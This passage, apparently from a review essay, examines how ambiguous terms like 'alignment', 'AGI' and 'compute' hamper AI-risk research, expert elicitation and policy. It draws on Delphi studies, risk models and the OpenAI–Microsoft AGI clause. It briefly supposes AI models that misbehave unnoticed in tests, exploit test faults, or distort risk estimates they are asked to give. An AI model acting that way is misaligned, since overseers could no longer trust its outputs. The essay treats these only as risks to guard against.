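The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. The taxonomy had an average importance of 15.2 and a cost-effectiveness of 0.51. It ranked tenth of 68 projects by raw score but moved up to ninth because the researchers listed a higher-scoring project under importance instead.

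One person's rating probably determined this result. The published average and spread match a set of ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the expert who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would have dropped to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness to about 0.21. The taxonomy would then have ranked below background checks for staff, at 0.48, and fallen out of the top ten by raw score. *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that its small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements and that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

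The formula is also a poor fit for glossaries. It assumes that all the efforts in an area share the credit equally, so each additional glossary contributes less than the one before but never does harm. But a standard vocabulary is useful because people share it. If half the field adopts one glossary and half adopts another, people could be worse off than with a single glossary.

Feedback on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that readers outside the research community also want clearer terms. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked three scholars for advice on governing AI in September 2024, and the report presents the resulting principles. The March 2025 draft received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from universities, business and civil society groups. Some readers found it confusing that the draft used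 "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence" for closely related things, while others appreciated the distinctions. Some asked for definitions of basic terms such as "AI model" and "AI system", and several objected that the section on reporting accidents did not precisely define "adverse event", "incident" or "harm".

The summary of responses shows that the same set of terms can help one reader and confuse another. It does not give the number of comments about definitions, and people who write to a working group are not a random sample. The working group's list of substantive changes includes more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of an adverse event, but no new definitions of the AI terms.

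The final text still has an example of the problem. Bommasani and colleagues refer to "computational costs measured in FLOP" and classify compute thresholds as "cost-level", together with the $100 million threshold in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. A computer scientist would understand that "cost" can mean a number of operations, but an economist could reasonably expect an amount of money.

### Experiments with probability words

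The closest controlled evidence on whether published definitions reduce misunderstanding comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, publishes a table that assigns numerical meanings to probability words. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The table works like a glossary, since readers have to look up the official meanings or remember them.

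Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people 13 sentences from the report and asked what probability the writers had in mind. They assigned participants at random to four versions:

- the sentences alone
- the sentences with access to the IPCC's table
- the sentences with the official numerical range printed next to each probability word
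- the sentences with a narrower range printed next to each word

Readers tended to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the official definitions, taking "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. They still did so when they had access to the table of definitions. Their interpretations also varied with their opinions about climate change. Readers came closer to the official meanings when the sentences themselves included the numbers.

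*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues, 2014) compared the table with numbers in the text, using 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. The same pattern appeared across the samples. Numbers in the text also helped readers tell the terms apart.

Part of this improvement is unsurprising, because someone who reads "very likely (above 90%)" can copy the number without learning anything about the phrase. That may still be enough for the reader of a report.

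Better understanding doesn't necessarily produce more agreement. Suppose one expert calls a catastrophe very likely, meaning 95%, and another calls it very unlikely, meaning 5%. A reader who takes these words to mean 70% and 30% sees a gap of 40 percentage points instead of 90. Giving the numbers would correct the misunderstanding but make the experts appear further apart. A glossary that had the same effect would appear to fail if a test measured only agreement.

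The experiments carry over to AI risk only in part. Most participants were members of the public, whereas specialists may know an official definition better but may also be more attached to the meaning they learned in their own field. Probability words also lie on a single scale, so Budescu and colleagues could check whether an answer was within the official range. "Alignment" has no such scale, so researchers could instead test a definition of it by describing several cases, such as Heron obeying a thief, and asking whether the model is aligned in each. If readers with the definition classified the cases more consistently than readers without it, the definition would have improved understanding. Researchers could also ask both groups how large the risk is, to see whether the definition had changed readers' judgement.

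*AI Security Priorities* recommends tests like these to measure whether proposed definitions improve understanding among different audiences. Until someone runs them, the climate experiments mainly support giving a term's meaning where the reader needs it. For example, "Heron is above the compute threshold" could become "Heron's training took 1.11 × 10^25 operations, including private synthetic data, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25." The second sentence is longer, but readers don't need a glossary to check it.

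### Mapping the meanings of "fairness"

Some researchers prefer to describe a word's different meanings and how they relate, rather than choose one. Maas's review of definitions does this for advanced AI, and the GenLaw glossary does it for terms that lawyers and computer scientists share. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) makes the most developed argument for this approach. It examines how law, social science, the humanities and computer science use "fairness", and offers a "Fairness Analytic", a set of dimensions for comparing what people mean by the word.

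US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and people argued bitterly over whether it was fair to Black defendants. Mulligan and colleagues, who use such programs as their main case, attribute part of the argument to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness. ProPublica's journalists, who criticised the program, compared how often it wrongly labelled Black and white defendants as high-risk. The program's maker compared how often Black and white defendants with the same label went on to reoffend.

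Both sides can be right about the figures. In an invented example, two groups have 100 defendants each, and the program labels some of them high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those labelled high-risk, how many reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Of those who don't reoffend, how many were labelled high-risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

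The program is fair by the maker's measure because the label is equally accurate in both groups, but unfair by the critics' measure because someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive the label. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally can't satisfy both measures.

A single definition of "fairness" would end the argument over the word by declaring one side wrong, while listing what each side means by it would show both that they can accept the same table of figures. They could then have a substantive argument about values, over which error matters more when a court decides whether to keep someone in jail.

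Mulligan and colleagues expect other benefits from such a map. It would help researchers see how work in different fields fits together, reveal political choices that might otherwise look like engineering decisions, and discourage people from reducing a complex idea to whichever version is easiest to calculate. They observe that specialists asked to be precise often fall back on their own field's approach and expect its rigour to persuade everyone else.

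The case study shows that the method can separate the meanings in a dispute that has already happened, but not that having the map would help people in a new dispute understand each other sooner. On that question, mapping has no better experimental support than a standard glossary.

### A three-column entry for "alignment"

A glossary entry for "alignment" could list each field's meanings side by side. The version below uses definitions that researchers, economists and lawyers have given for the word or the ideas closest to it.

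| | Computer science | Economics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to align | a model's behaviour, or its propensity to use its capabilities in a certain way | an agent's incentives | the conduct of a person, a company or an AI agent |
| With what | the intentions, values or norms of people the speaker should name | the interests of the person who delegates the task | duties to the user and to the public |
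| How to check | test the model, including where it could misbehave unnoticed | compare the result with the best one available | compare the conduct with what the duty required at the time |
| If Heron helps a thief | aligned with its user but not with its developer's intentions | aligned with the thief, at a cost to other people | the thief breaks the law, and the developer may have breached a duty |
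| Common mistake | treating any rise in test scores as better alignment | assuming that shared aims are enough | assuming that "aligned" is already a legal standard |

The entry also needs a note on ordinary uses of the verb "align". Bommasani and colleagues write that policymakers can "align incentives" to protect consumers, which is close to the economist's sense. They also recommend thresholds that align with the purpose of a regulation, which concerns whether a rule fits its aim rather than how an AI model behaves.

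With this entry, the policy memo could replace its claim that capability is rising faster than alignment. The new claim might read, "This year's models find twice as many security flaws as last year's, but ignore their developers' limits just as often." The economist could accept this and still ask what the limits are worth, and the lawyer could ask whether the developers have a duty to enforce them.

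The columns are only a guide, since usage also varies within each field. Numbering the senses, as Chalmers recommends, would avoid inferring what someone means from their profession. A writer could then specify "alignment-1, with the developer's written instructions" and leave the other senses for readers who need them.

### The case against a single glossary

One objection to a single official glossary is that the meanings of terms keep changing. According to *AI Security Priorities*, research on "AI security" a decade ago mostly concerned inputs that fool a classifier and attacks on training data. The term now also covers protecting a model's parameters from theft, using AI to defend computer systems, and containing AI agents that might attack the systems they run on. A definition fixed ten years ago would leave out much of the field's current work.

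Formal standards are updated slowly. The national standards body DIN gives October 2025 as the start of work on a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, more than three years after the standard was published. The British standards catalogue lists the July 2022 text as current but under review. The slow pace is partly deliberate, because companies can't design products around a standard that changes every month. But it is a problem for terms like "compute", because changes in developers' methods can alter what needs to be counted within a year.

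Another objection is that a glossary gives power to the people who write it. Mulligan and colleagues compare vocabularies to infrastructure such as bridges, where someone has to decide who benefits. For example, when counting training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, leaves out discarded versions of a model, while Casper and colleagues include them. If an official glossary adopted either rule, it would affect which companies have legal duties, even though the entry looked like a technical definition. A committee with members from several fields reduces this risk, but the people with time to attend its meetings may not be those the definition affects.

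Defenders of glossaries can reply that each entry should have a scope and a date. Under "training compute", a glossary could list both the European Commission's 2025 counting rule for the 10^25 threshold and California's statutory rule for its 10^26 threshold. When a rule changes, the editors would add a new entry and keep the old one so that people could still interpret earlier documents. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a similar "living glossary", with usage examples, common confusions and more than one definition where usage varies. The agenda also warns that standardising too early can suppress useful differences, and that some disagreements about terms reflect different assumptions or goals, which editors should record rather than try to remove.

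A glossary with several entries for the same term works well for researchers, who can cite whichever entry they mean. It helps legislators less, because they have to choose one entry and decide what happens when it changes. If a statute refers to a specific edition, the definition stays fixed while the technology changes. If it refers to the latest edition, a standards committee can change a company's legal duties without a vote in the legislature.

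## Whether workshops and expert elicitation bring people closer

People at a workshop can ask each other what a word means, but they do so only if they notice a misunderstanding, which can take some time. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements, tries to settle what a question means before anyone gives a final answer. How both methods work is well documented, but there is very little evidence that either brings experts' judgements of AI risk closer together by helping them understand each other.

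### Words in four workshops

The clearest record of a misunderstanding over words comes from the first Generative AI and Law (GenLaw) workshop, which brought computer scientists and lawyers to Honolulu in July 2023. About 40 of them spent the second day in roundtable discussions. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that computer scientists used "pre-training" for the early, general-purpose stage of training, while lawyers thought it meant preparing the data before training began. A lawyer who read that Heron took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain would therefore assume that the figure excluded the main training.

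Many of the computer scientists didn't know that "harm" has a specific meaning in law and doesn't cover every bad outcome. "Privacy" caused less trouble because both groups already knew that they define it very differently, and they allowed for this when they read each other's work. Computer scientists have formal definitions, such as a mathematical limit on what published results can reveal about one person, while lawyers protect a much wider range of interests. Differences that nobody has noticed may therefore do more damage than well-known ones, even when they are smaller.

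According to Cooper and colleagues, participants found common meanings only by talking, "often only after many false starts". They then wrote a glossary, which leaves "privacy" undefined because a short entry could not cover it. The organisers concluded that the field needs glossaries, better metaphors and up-to-date knowledge of the technology. Their account is good evidence that specialists can misunderstand each other without realising it. But nobody tested whether participants understood each other better afterwards, or whether the glossary would have helped another group avoid the false starts.

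A foresight workshop brings people from several fields together to discuss possible futures, often as scenarios. In October 2022, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) invited 11 outside experts and nine of its own staff to one on future AI risks. The workshop summary reports agreement that AI systems would probably pass an important milestone towards AGI once they could act directly on the world, for example through the internet. The summary doesn't define AGI, so two experts could agree on the milestone but mean different things by AGI.

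The OECD summary also uses "alignment" and "compute" in several senses. It describes alignment as agreement between a system's outputs and "the user's goals or broader human values", but a user's goals can conflict with those values. It uses "compute" when discussing falling prices, the growing number of operations used in training, and the hardware that countries have. The participants may have understood from context which sense was meant. However, the meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which nobody reveals who said what, so readers can't check whether the experts who agreed meant the same thing.

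Koch, Paaßen and Herbert, in *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, describe a workshop in Bielefeld, Germany, for researchers from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience, mathematics and social science. A recurring concern was that scientists don't even agree on what present AI systems can do. Koch and colleagues suggest this is partly because some researchers study the harm from overestimating AI and others the harm from underestimating it. The two groups could accept the same test results and still disagree about what a system can do, since the success rate it needs depends on its use.

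The Bielefeld participants agreed that consciousness and capability are different concepts, and that consciousness has little effect on how risky a system is. The organisers went further and concluded that "signs of agreement are emerging" against further massive scaling of AI models. Their account mentions no vote or comparison of views before and after the meeting. "Scaling" can mean more parameters, data or operations, so people who support the conclusion might still disagree about which projects to stop.

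The most recent of these meetings brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report broad agreement that benchmarks should be tailored to particular risk scenarios, and an emerging consensus that the field needs several risk models, not one. A risk model here is a structured account of how a hazard leads to harm, often with a probability for each step. (Jackson and colleagues avoid the bare word "model" for it where they can, so that nobody confuses it with an AI model.)

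Participants disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. Extra detail can make a model more realistic, but it requires data that often don't exist. It also increases the number of possible dependencies, from 10 pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten. The disagreement is substantive, so a shared definition of "detail" wouldn't end it.

The paper combines the discussion with later analysis, and some of its writers had developed the two modelling methods it compares, so its judgement of the emerging consensus is not independent. It does make the useful point that agreement on how safeguards rank can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. If one risk model estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks at $1 billion and another at $10 billion, but both rank the same three safeguards in the same order, an official can choose a safeguard without knowing which figure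 is right.

### Turning a claim into a question

Jackson and colleagues criticise the phrase "meaningful uplift", which people use for AI assistance in making biological weapons. They accept that it identifies a real concern, but say that it isn't precise enough to enforce consistently. In a 2002 paper on uncertainty in ecology and conservation biology, Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Mark Burgman offered a way to analyse such phrases. They distinguished epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the facts, from linguistic uncertainty, which comes from the language used to describe them. Biologists who don't know how many frogs live in a valley can count them, but they can't settle whether a population of 500 is "small" by counting.

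The claim "Models will soon have dangerous cyber capability" contains several kinds of linguistic uncertainty. "Soon" is vague, because no particular day separates soon from later. "Capability" is ambiguous between a test score, an underlying ability and an economic effect. "Dangerous" depends on context, since an attack that a bank would stop could shut down a village clinic. "Models" is underspecified and might include systems that only their developers can use. Regan, Colyvan and Burgman also count theoretical terms whose future use is still open as a source of linguistic uncertainty. A similar problem arises when "AI security" acquires new meanings.

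Decision analysts find such problems by imagining an observer who knows every fact about the past and the future but can't guess what anyone means. If she would have to ask for an explanation before answering a question, the question isn't clear enough yet. The table shows what she might ask about the claim and one set of answers.

| Part of the claim | What the observer would ask | Choice made here |
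|---|---|---|
| "models" | Which ones? | any model that the public can download or pay to use |
| "soon" | By what date? | 31 December 2027 |
| "dangerous cyber" | Which attack, on what target? | copying a marked file from the main server of a simulated company network with up-to-date software and working intrusion alarms |
| "capability" | How reliably, at what cost and with what help? | at least 5 successes in 10 attempts, for at most $500 each, with any software tools but no human help |
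| not stated | Are the developer's safeguards switched on? | yes, and a refusal counts as a failure |
| not stated | What if the model exploits a fault in the test? | the attempt counts as a failure |
| not stated | Who decides? | the UK AI Security Institute, in a report it publishes by 31 March 2028 |
| not stated | What if it publishes no such test? | nobody scores the question |

The question then becomes "If the UK AI Security Institute publishes results of this test by 31 March 2028, will they show that a public model passed by the end of 2027?" An expert can give a probability, and anyone can later check the answer.

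Each of these choices can change the forecast. Someone who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of a model would switch the safeguards off. An economist might raise the cost limit, because criminals would spend $5,000 to steal $1 million. If a missing report counted as "no", an expert who was sure that models could pass, but doubted that the institute would run the test, would have to give a low probability. Others would then mistake her doubts about the institute for doubts about AI.

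The precise question is also narrower than the original claim. Models may still be able to damage a power station if the answer is "no", and criminals may still prefer cheaper methods if it is "yes". A panel would need several such questions to cover what people mean by "dangerous cyber capability", and people could dispute which questions to include.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

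In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers then show them the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, sometimes several times. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Many Delphi studies seek consensus, but some look for disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "Policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts in mid-2024. The first round was meant to find the issues they disagreed on most, such as the risks of AI and the gaps in EU rules.

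The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It works as follows:

1. The organisers define a quantity and check that the all-knowing observer could give its value without asking what they meant.
2. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
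3. The experts see one another's anonymous estimates and discuss the reasons for them. If they have read the question differently, the organisers clarify it.
4. Each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
5. The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging them. Nobody has to agree with the result.

Before the organisers combine the experts' ranges, they have to convert them to the same confidence level. Otherwise, one expert might look more certain than another only because she chose a lower level of confidence. Suppose an expert estimates that 4% of ransomware attacks succeed and is 60% confident in a range of 2% to 8%. To convert her range to 80% confidence, the organisers can multiply the distance between her estimate and each limit by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 4 − 2 × 80/60, or about 1.3%, and the upper limit becomes 4 + 4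 × 80/60, or about 9.3%.

The discussion in step 3 lets experts discover misunderstandings. Suppose five experts first answer the question about the simulated network with 10%, 15%, 20%, 70% and 80%. The last two then learn that they had wrongly assumed the safeguards would be off. They change their answers to 20% and 25%, and the range shrinks from 70 percentage points to 15. The answers would look the same if these two had understood the question and given in because they were outnumbered. To tell the difference, the organisers need to record why people changed their answers.

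### Risk models that use experts' estimates

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the IDEA protocol to turn claims about AI capability into estimates of harm. They choose a scenario, divide it into quantities that experts can estimate, and estimate each one for attackers who use little or no AI. They then choose indicators, such as benchmark results, and ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given result. Finally, a computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to show how likely different totals are.

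Murray and colleagues object to words such as "significantly" because a forecast that AI will significantly increase damage is hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly figures show no change, its makers know they need to review it.

The formula for a scenario is roughly

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

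In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000, so the yearly damage is $100 million. Two experts then estimate the effect of a new AI model.

| | Without AI | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 3.6% |
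| Damage per success | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Yearly damage | $100 million | $270 million | $270 million |

The two respondents agree on the total but not on how AI will affect attacks. The first expects it to make each attack more effective, while the second expects many more attacks against slightly better defences. The organisers would have missed this disagreement if they had asked only for the total.

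*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach in two rounds with nine cybersecurity experts, a "convenience" sample of people the researchers could easily reach. The experts didn't have to decide what "capable" meant, because the researchers asked about specific levels of performance on a benchmark. But they still had to judge how much a model at that level would help a real criminal, which is a question of fact, not definition.

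This precision takes a lot of work. One ransomware model had ten quantities and five benchmark levels, so each expert had to make 50 sets of four estimates, or 200 numbers a round. The process took weeks or months. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants considered using general forecasters or language models instead of scarce specialists. Some had doubts about language models, whose accuracy on such questions nobody has established. Using AI to estimate the risks of AI is also circular, since a capable enough model might have reasons to distort the answer.

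### What 272 experts understood by harm

In the largest recent study of this kind, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three Delphi rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts they recruited, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Except for a question about their top concerns, the experts rated only risks in their own areas, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

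Everyone saw standard definitions of the risks. To rate severity, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities.

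Despite the definitions, the experts' comments show that they read the scale differently. Some divided $100 billion by five years and concluded that AI scams, at more than $20 billion a year, were already catastrophic. But the scale describes a loss of this size as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. An expert who relied on that phrase would give a far lower probability than one who relied on the dollar figure.

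Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole gained. A third asked whether to count all the harm AI systems do, or only the harm beyond what people would have suffered without them. The scale also had a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones. Saeri and colleagues had raised the upper threshold after a pilot test with six experts, and they acknowledge the gap.

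The definitions of capability and alignment could also be read in different ways. "Dangerous capabilities" referred to what AI systems can do, but "capability" was also one of the three parts of an organisation's "responsibility", where it meant the organisation's skills and resources for dealing with a risk. The risk closest to misalignment was AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". One expert objected that today's tools can't create their own goals, while another rated the same risk by considering side effects and misread instructions, which can occur without an AI creating its own goals.

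Some risks also overlapped. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". They left the ratings for AI welfare out of the main figures because experts had trouble applying a scale that measures harm to humans, and some were unsure whether the question was about harm to AI or to people.

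Saeri and colleagues say that one purpose of the Delphi method is to reduce "artificial disagreement", including disagreement from misunderstood definitions. Some experts changed their ratings after reading other people's reasons. One gave regulators a higher responsibility rating after further thought, and another decided that schools were more vulnerable than they had first seemed. But others used the later rounds to defend their reading of a term. One kept a low responsibility rating for regulators, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is.

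The published results don't include how far the answers narrowed between rounds, so they don't show whether the discussion brought the experts closer. The data are public, so other researchers could compare the rounds, but they would have to follow the same people because 58 experts didn't finish. If those with the most unusual views dropped out, the range of answers would shrink even if nobody changed their mind. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, so experts may have left a rating unchanged out of conviction or just to finish quickly.

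When experts in the study rated who is vulnerable, they reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule for consensus may explain part of this difference. It required at least 90% of experts to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to choose the median itself (the supplement gives the second figure as 50%). If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, because there is nothing higher. But the median can be 3 when 40% choose 3, 30% choose 2 and 30% choose 4. Everyone is then within one point of the median, but too few chose the median itself for consensus.

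Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely a matter of facts and disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. The experts' comments suggest that language also played a part. One expert argued that users suffer from attacks on AI systems but are not "vulnerable" to them, because developers and the companies that deploy AI are the ones exposed. But the study's definition of vulnerability included both exposure to a risk and how much harm it would do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, gives both parts of the definition with the result, which should help readers avoid the same confusion.

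### Four months of persuasion

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much more time to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, of whom 89 were superforecasters and most of the others were experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and could revise them. Superforecasters and experts worked in mixed teams, and participants were rewarded for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

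The main outcomes had numerical definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Even so, the AI experts' final median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the institute later wrote that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months. The adversarial collaboration that followed in 2023 involved fewer people and more intensive discussion, but had a similar result.

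The tournament is good evidence that people can keep disagreeing even when they have a clear question and plenty of time. The definitions specify how many people must die, so the groups are unlikely to have meant different things by "extinction". They may still have differed over when AI counts as the cause, for instance if people used AI to start a nuclear war. The tournament didn't include a group without definitions, and the gap might have been wider if each side had used its own idea of a catastrophe.

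The tournament's figures are not directly comparable with those of the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 in such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, while the highest figure in their own study is at least 60 times as large. But a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths in the tournament, and only a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion in the Delphi study. The participants also differed, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk specialists who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

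### Why narrower answers are not enough

Experts' answers may move closer together because the experts have understood each other better, learned something, or simply given way. This convergence may not make the result more accurate. Suppose five experts put the probability of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 100%, an average of 40%. After seeing these answers, each moves halfway towards the average, to 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 70%. The range has halved, from 90 percentage points to 45, but the average is still 40%. If the organisers report the average, their forecast is exactly as accurate as before, although it now seems to have more support.

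As with probability words, better understanding can also make experts' answers differ more. Two experts might both give a 50% chance that models will "soon have dangerous cyber capability", when he has in mind a simple attack ten years from now and she a complex attack next year. If they agree to forecast a complex attack ten years from now, his answer may fall to 20% and hers rise to 90%.

Researchers could isolate the effect of definitions by randomly assigning experts to four groups and asking everyone the same question twice. Between the two rounds, one group would discuss and agree on a definition, one would see other people's answers, one would do both, and one would only think again. The figures below are invented and give the range of answers in percentage points.

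| Between the two rounds | First range | Second range |
|---|---|---|
| Think again | 40 | 36 |
| Agree on a definition | 40 | 28 |
| See other people's answers | 40 | 24 |
| Do both | 40 | 20 |

With these figures, researchers who studied only the last group would find that the range had halved and might attribute the whole change to the definition. The other groups show that reconsidering an answer narrows the range by 4 points, and that seeing other people's answers has a larger effect than agreeing on a definition. Once experts have seen the answers, the definition narrows the range by only another 4 points. None of the studies described here compared groups this way.

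The researchers would also have to test understanding directly, with borderline cases like those suggested for testing glossaries. One case could be a model that enters the simulated network with a password a tester left behind by mistake.

Researchers can check accuracy only on questions that resolve soon enough. A panel could forecast test results or ransomware losses for the coming year, and the researchers could compare the four groups' errors. That would help with near-term forecasts, but a group that predicts next year's losses well may not be good at estimating the risk of extinction by 2100.

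## What unclear and shifting terms have cost

Defining every term in a risk model can take weeks of experts' time, which is justified only if leaving terms unclear does more harm than losing that time. Critics blame unclear terms for five kinds of harm. For most of these, the evidence shows that a term had several meanings, but not that this harmed anyone.

| Kind of cost | Documented | Argued but not shown |
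|---|---|---|
| Invalid comparisons | two published "hallucination rates" for the same model differ twelvefold | that buyers or officials chose badly because of such figures |
| Rules that companies can game | gaps in the rules for counting training compute | that developers have used the gaps |
| Research on the wrong problem | researchers use "alignment" for different goals | that the word has drawn effort away from more serious risks |
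| Misled policymakers | lawyers expected too much of an "explainable" AI tool | that a law turned out worse as a result |
| Contract disputes | OpenAI and Microsoft twice changed the role of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in their agreement | that the unclear definition was the reason |

### From bad comparisons to bad laws

Invalid comparisons are the easiest to document because anyone can check the figures. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found rates of 51% and 92% for the same models. Both show an improvement, but the tests evidently measure different things. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 4.2% with Artificial Analysis's figure for a rival model would think Astra far more truthful even if the two models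 were equally truthful. Two Stanford researchers also complained that OpenAI changed the 4.2% to 2.0% after the launch and then changed it back.

The gaming of rules is mostly a prediction. Casper and colleagues warn that developers will exploit gaps in how compute is counted, and they base this warning on developers' incentives.

The claim about research effort is harder to test. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) cites work by Miceli and colleagues arguing that the word "bias" makes discrimination look like a technical fault and draws attention away from its social causes. To document an effect on research effort, someone would have to show that the word changed which projects researchers chose. Borrowed words have also helped research. Psychologists' ideas about reward and learning influenced computer scientists' algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists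 explain what dopamine neurons do.

There is some direct evidence that lawyers misunderstand technical terms. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) cites a study in which lawyers expected an explainable AI tool to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts, which many AI systems can't do. Law and computer science also use the key words in conflicting ways. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen call a model "interpretable" if its own workings are open to inspection, and "explainable" if a separate method accounts for its answers afterwards. The computer scientists Abdul and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" for the separate methods.

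A law that required hospitals to use "interpretable" AI could mean either that a hospital must replace an opaque model or that it may keep the model and add a program that explains its answers. Mansi and Riedl warn of confusion about what regulations mean, but they don't identify a law that failed because of it.

### AGI in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreements

The best-documented case is the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, where a disputed term affected who owned what. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the Charter's.

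According to a report in The Information that Willison quotes, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test can give a different result from the Charter's definition. A system might earn the money by being very good at selling advertisements, even if it couldn't do most jobs. Competition might also drive prices so low that a system able to do most jobs never earned it.

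Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI (2025) then announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that no longer depended on such a declaration.

| What was at stake | October 2025 | April 2026 |
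|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | until 2032, and exclusive until AGI | until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Microsoft's cloud had exclusive rights to the programming interface until AGI | allowed for all products |

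To take invented figures, if OpenAI owed Microsoft 10% of $50 billion in yearly revenue, a decision by the panel one year earlier would have saved it $5 billion. Yet The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed who would be on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In a joint statement in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), they confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged, but again did not give it.

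The 2025 terms, at least as announced, also used "compute" loosely. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds" larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today". The announcement gives no number or unit, so readers can't tell whether the thresholds apply to operations or hardware.

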